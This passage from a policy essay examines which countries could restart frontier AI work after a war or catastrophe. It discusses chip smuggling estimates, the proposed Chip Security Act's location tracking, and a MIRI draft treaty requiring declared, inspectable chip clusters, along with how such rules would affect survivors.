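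Chips would attract some of the expertise needed to use them, though, because people can travel. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both took in German rocket engineers, who went on to work on missiles. Researchers who survived the destruction of San Francisco or Beijing would want to go where there were accelerators to work with, and a country with a large working cluster could also offer them food and safety.

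A country with experts, a stable government and plenty of hydroelectric power might also import chips from places that could not run them. Power stations are harder to move than chips or experts. If chips were plentiful relative to electricity, as they probably would be after a large nuclear war, owning a working power station near a data centre could matter more than owning the data centre's chips. Ranking countries by chips alone is therefore most informative after a war limited to Taiwan, when power and experts would still be available almost everywhere.

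### Finding and gathering the chips in advance

Governments don't have complete records of where AI chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Hidden chips matter more when nobody can make new ones, since a country could rank higher in computing power than its rivals had thought.

The US Congress is considering a limited remedy, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. It would require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted to forbidden destinations. The options include inspections, company statements and signals that show a chip's location. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia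 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the location software, says it would not let anyone switch a chip off. A chip that lost contact with its maker after a catastrophe would therefore keep working.

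*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more ambitious proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s would also need two years to do 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the treaty would ban training.

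Authorities would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. They would aim to monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest covered clusters could take two years, although the treaty's text sets a 120-day deadline for all covered clusters. Investigators would compare owners' declarations with sales records, look for unusual heat and electricity use, interview technicians and reward whistleblowers. Inspectors would then visit suspicious sites.

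Large data centres would stay where they were, and most clusters under 1,000 H100e would move to bigger, guarded sites. Owners would keep legal title to their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

The proposal is about preventing superintelligence, so its effects on a restart after a catastrophe have to be inferred. Each member country would have to submit a register of the location, type and number of chips at every declared site, and update it at least every 90 days. Survivors with a copy would know where to look for chips. But both superpowers would also have this information, and in a war between them they could use it as a list of targets.

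Combining small clusters into larger sites would make each surviving site more useful but total loss more likely. Suppose a country has 20 clusters of 500 H100e, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving. At least one would almost certainly survive, but none is large enough to repeat a run like V4-Pro's within a year. If all 10,000 H100e were at one site with the same chance of surviving, the country would have a 50 per cent chance of being able to repeat the run, but would otherwise have nothing.

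The limit of 16 H100e would also restrict people outside the declared sites. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 18 H100s at 4 bits per parameter, just over the limit. Survivors with an undeclared cluster could run a more heavily compressed version or a smaller model, but they couldn't train anything close to the frontier. Restarting serious work would depend on whoever controlled the declared sites, most likely the host government and its guards. Remote owners would have little control once the network failed.

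Several of the draft's other rules would leave survivors with less to work with. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission, so there would be fewer spares. Limits on production would let owners replace old chips and expand modestly, but the fleet would be older than today's and wear out sooner. Over decades, bans on much AI research would reduce the number of people who knew how to train a large model.

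Scher and colleagues want gathered chips to be easy to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the word "destroy". They also hope inspectors will eventually be able to supervise chips remotely through new security features, which they think could take two to five years to develop. After a catastrophe, chips that only reported their use would keep working without inspectors, but chips that needed regular permission from a distant authority could all shut down if that authority were lost, no matter who held them.
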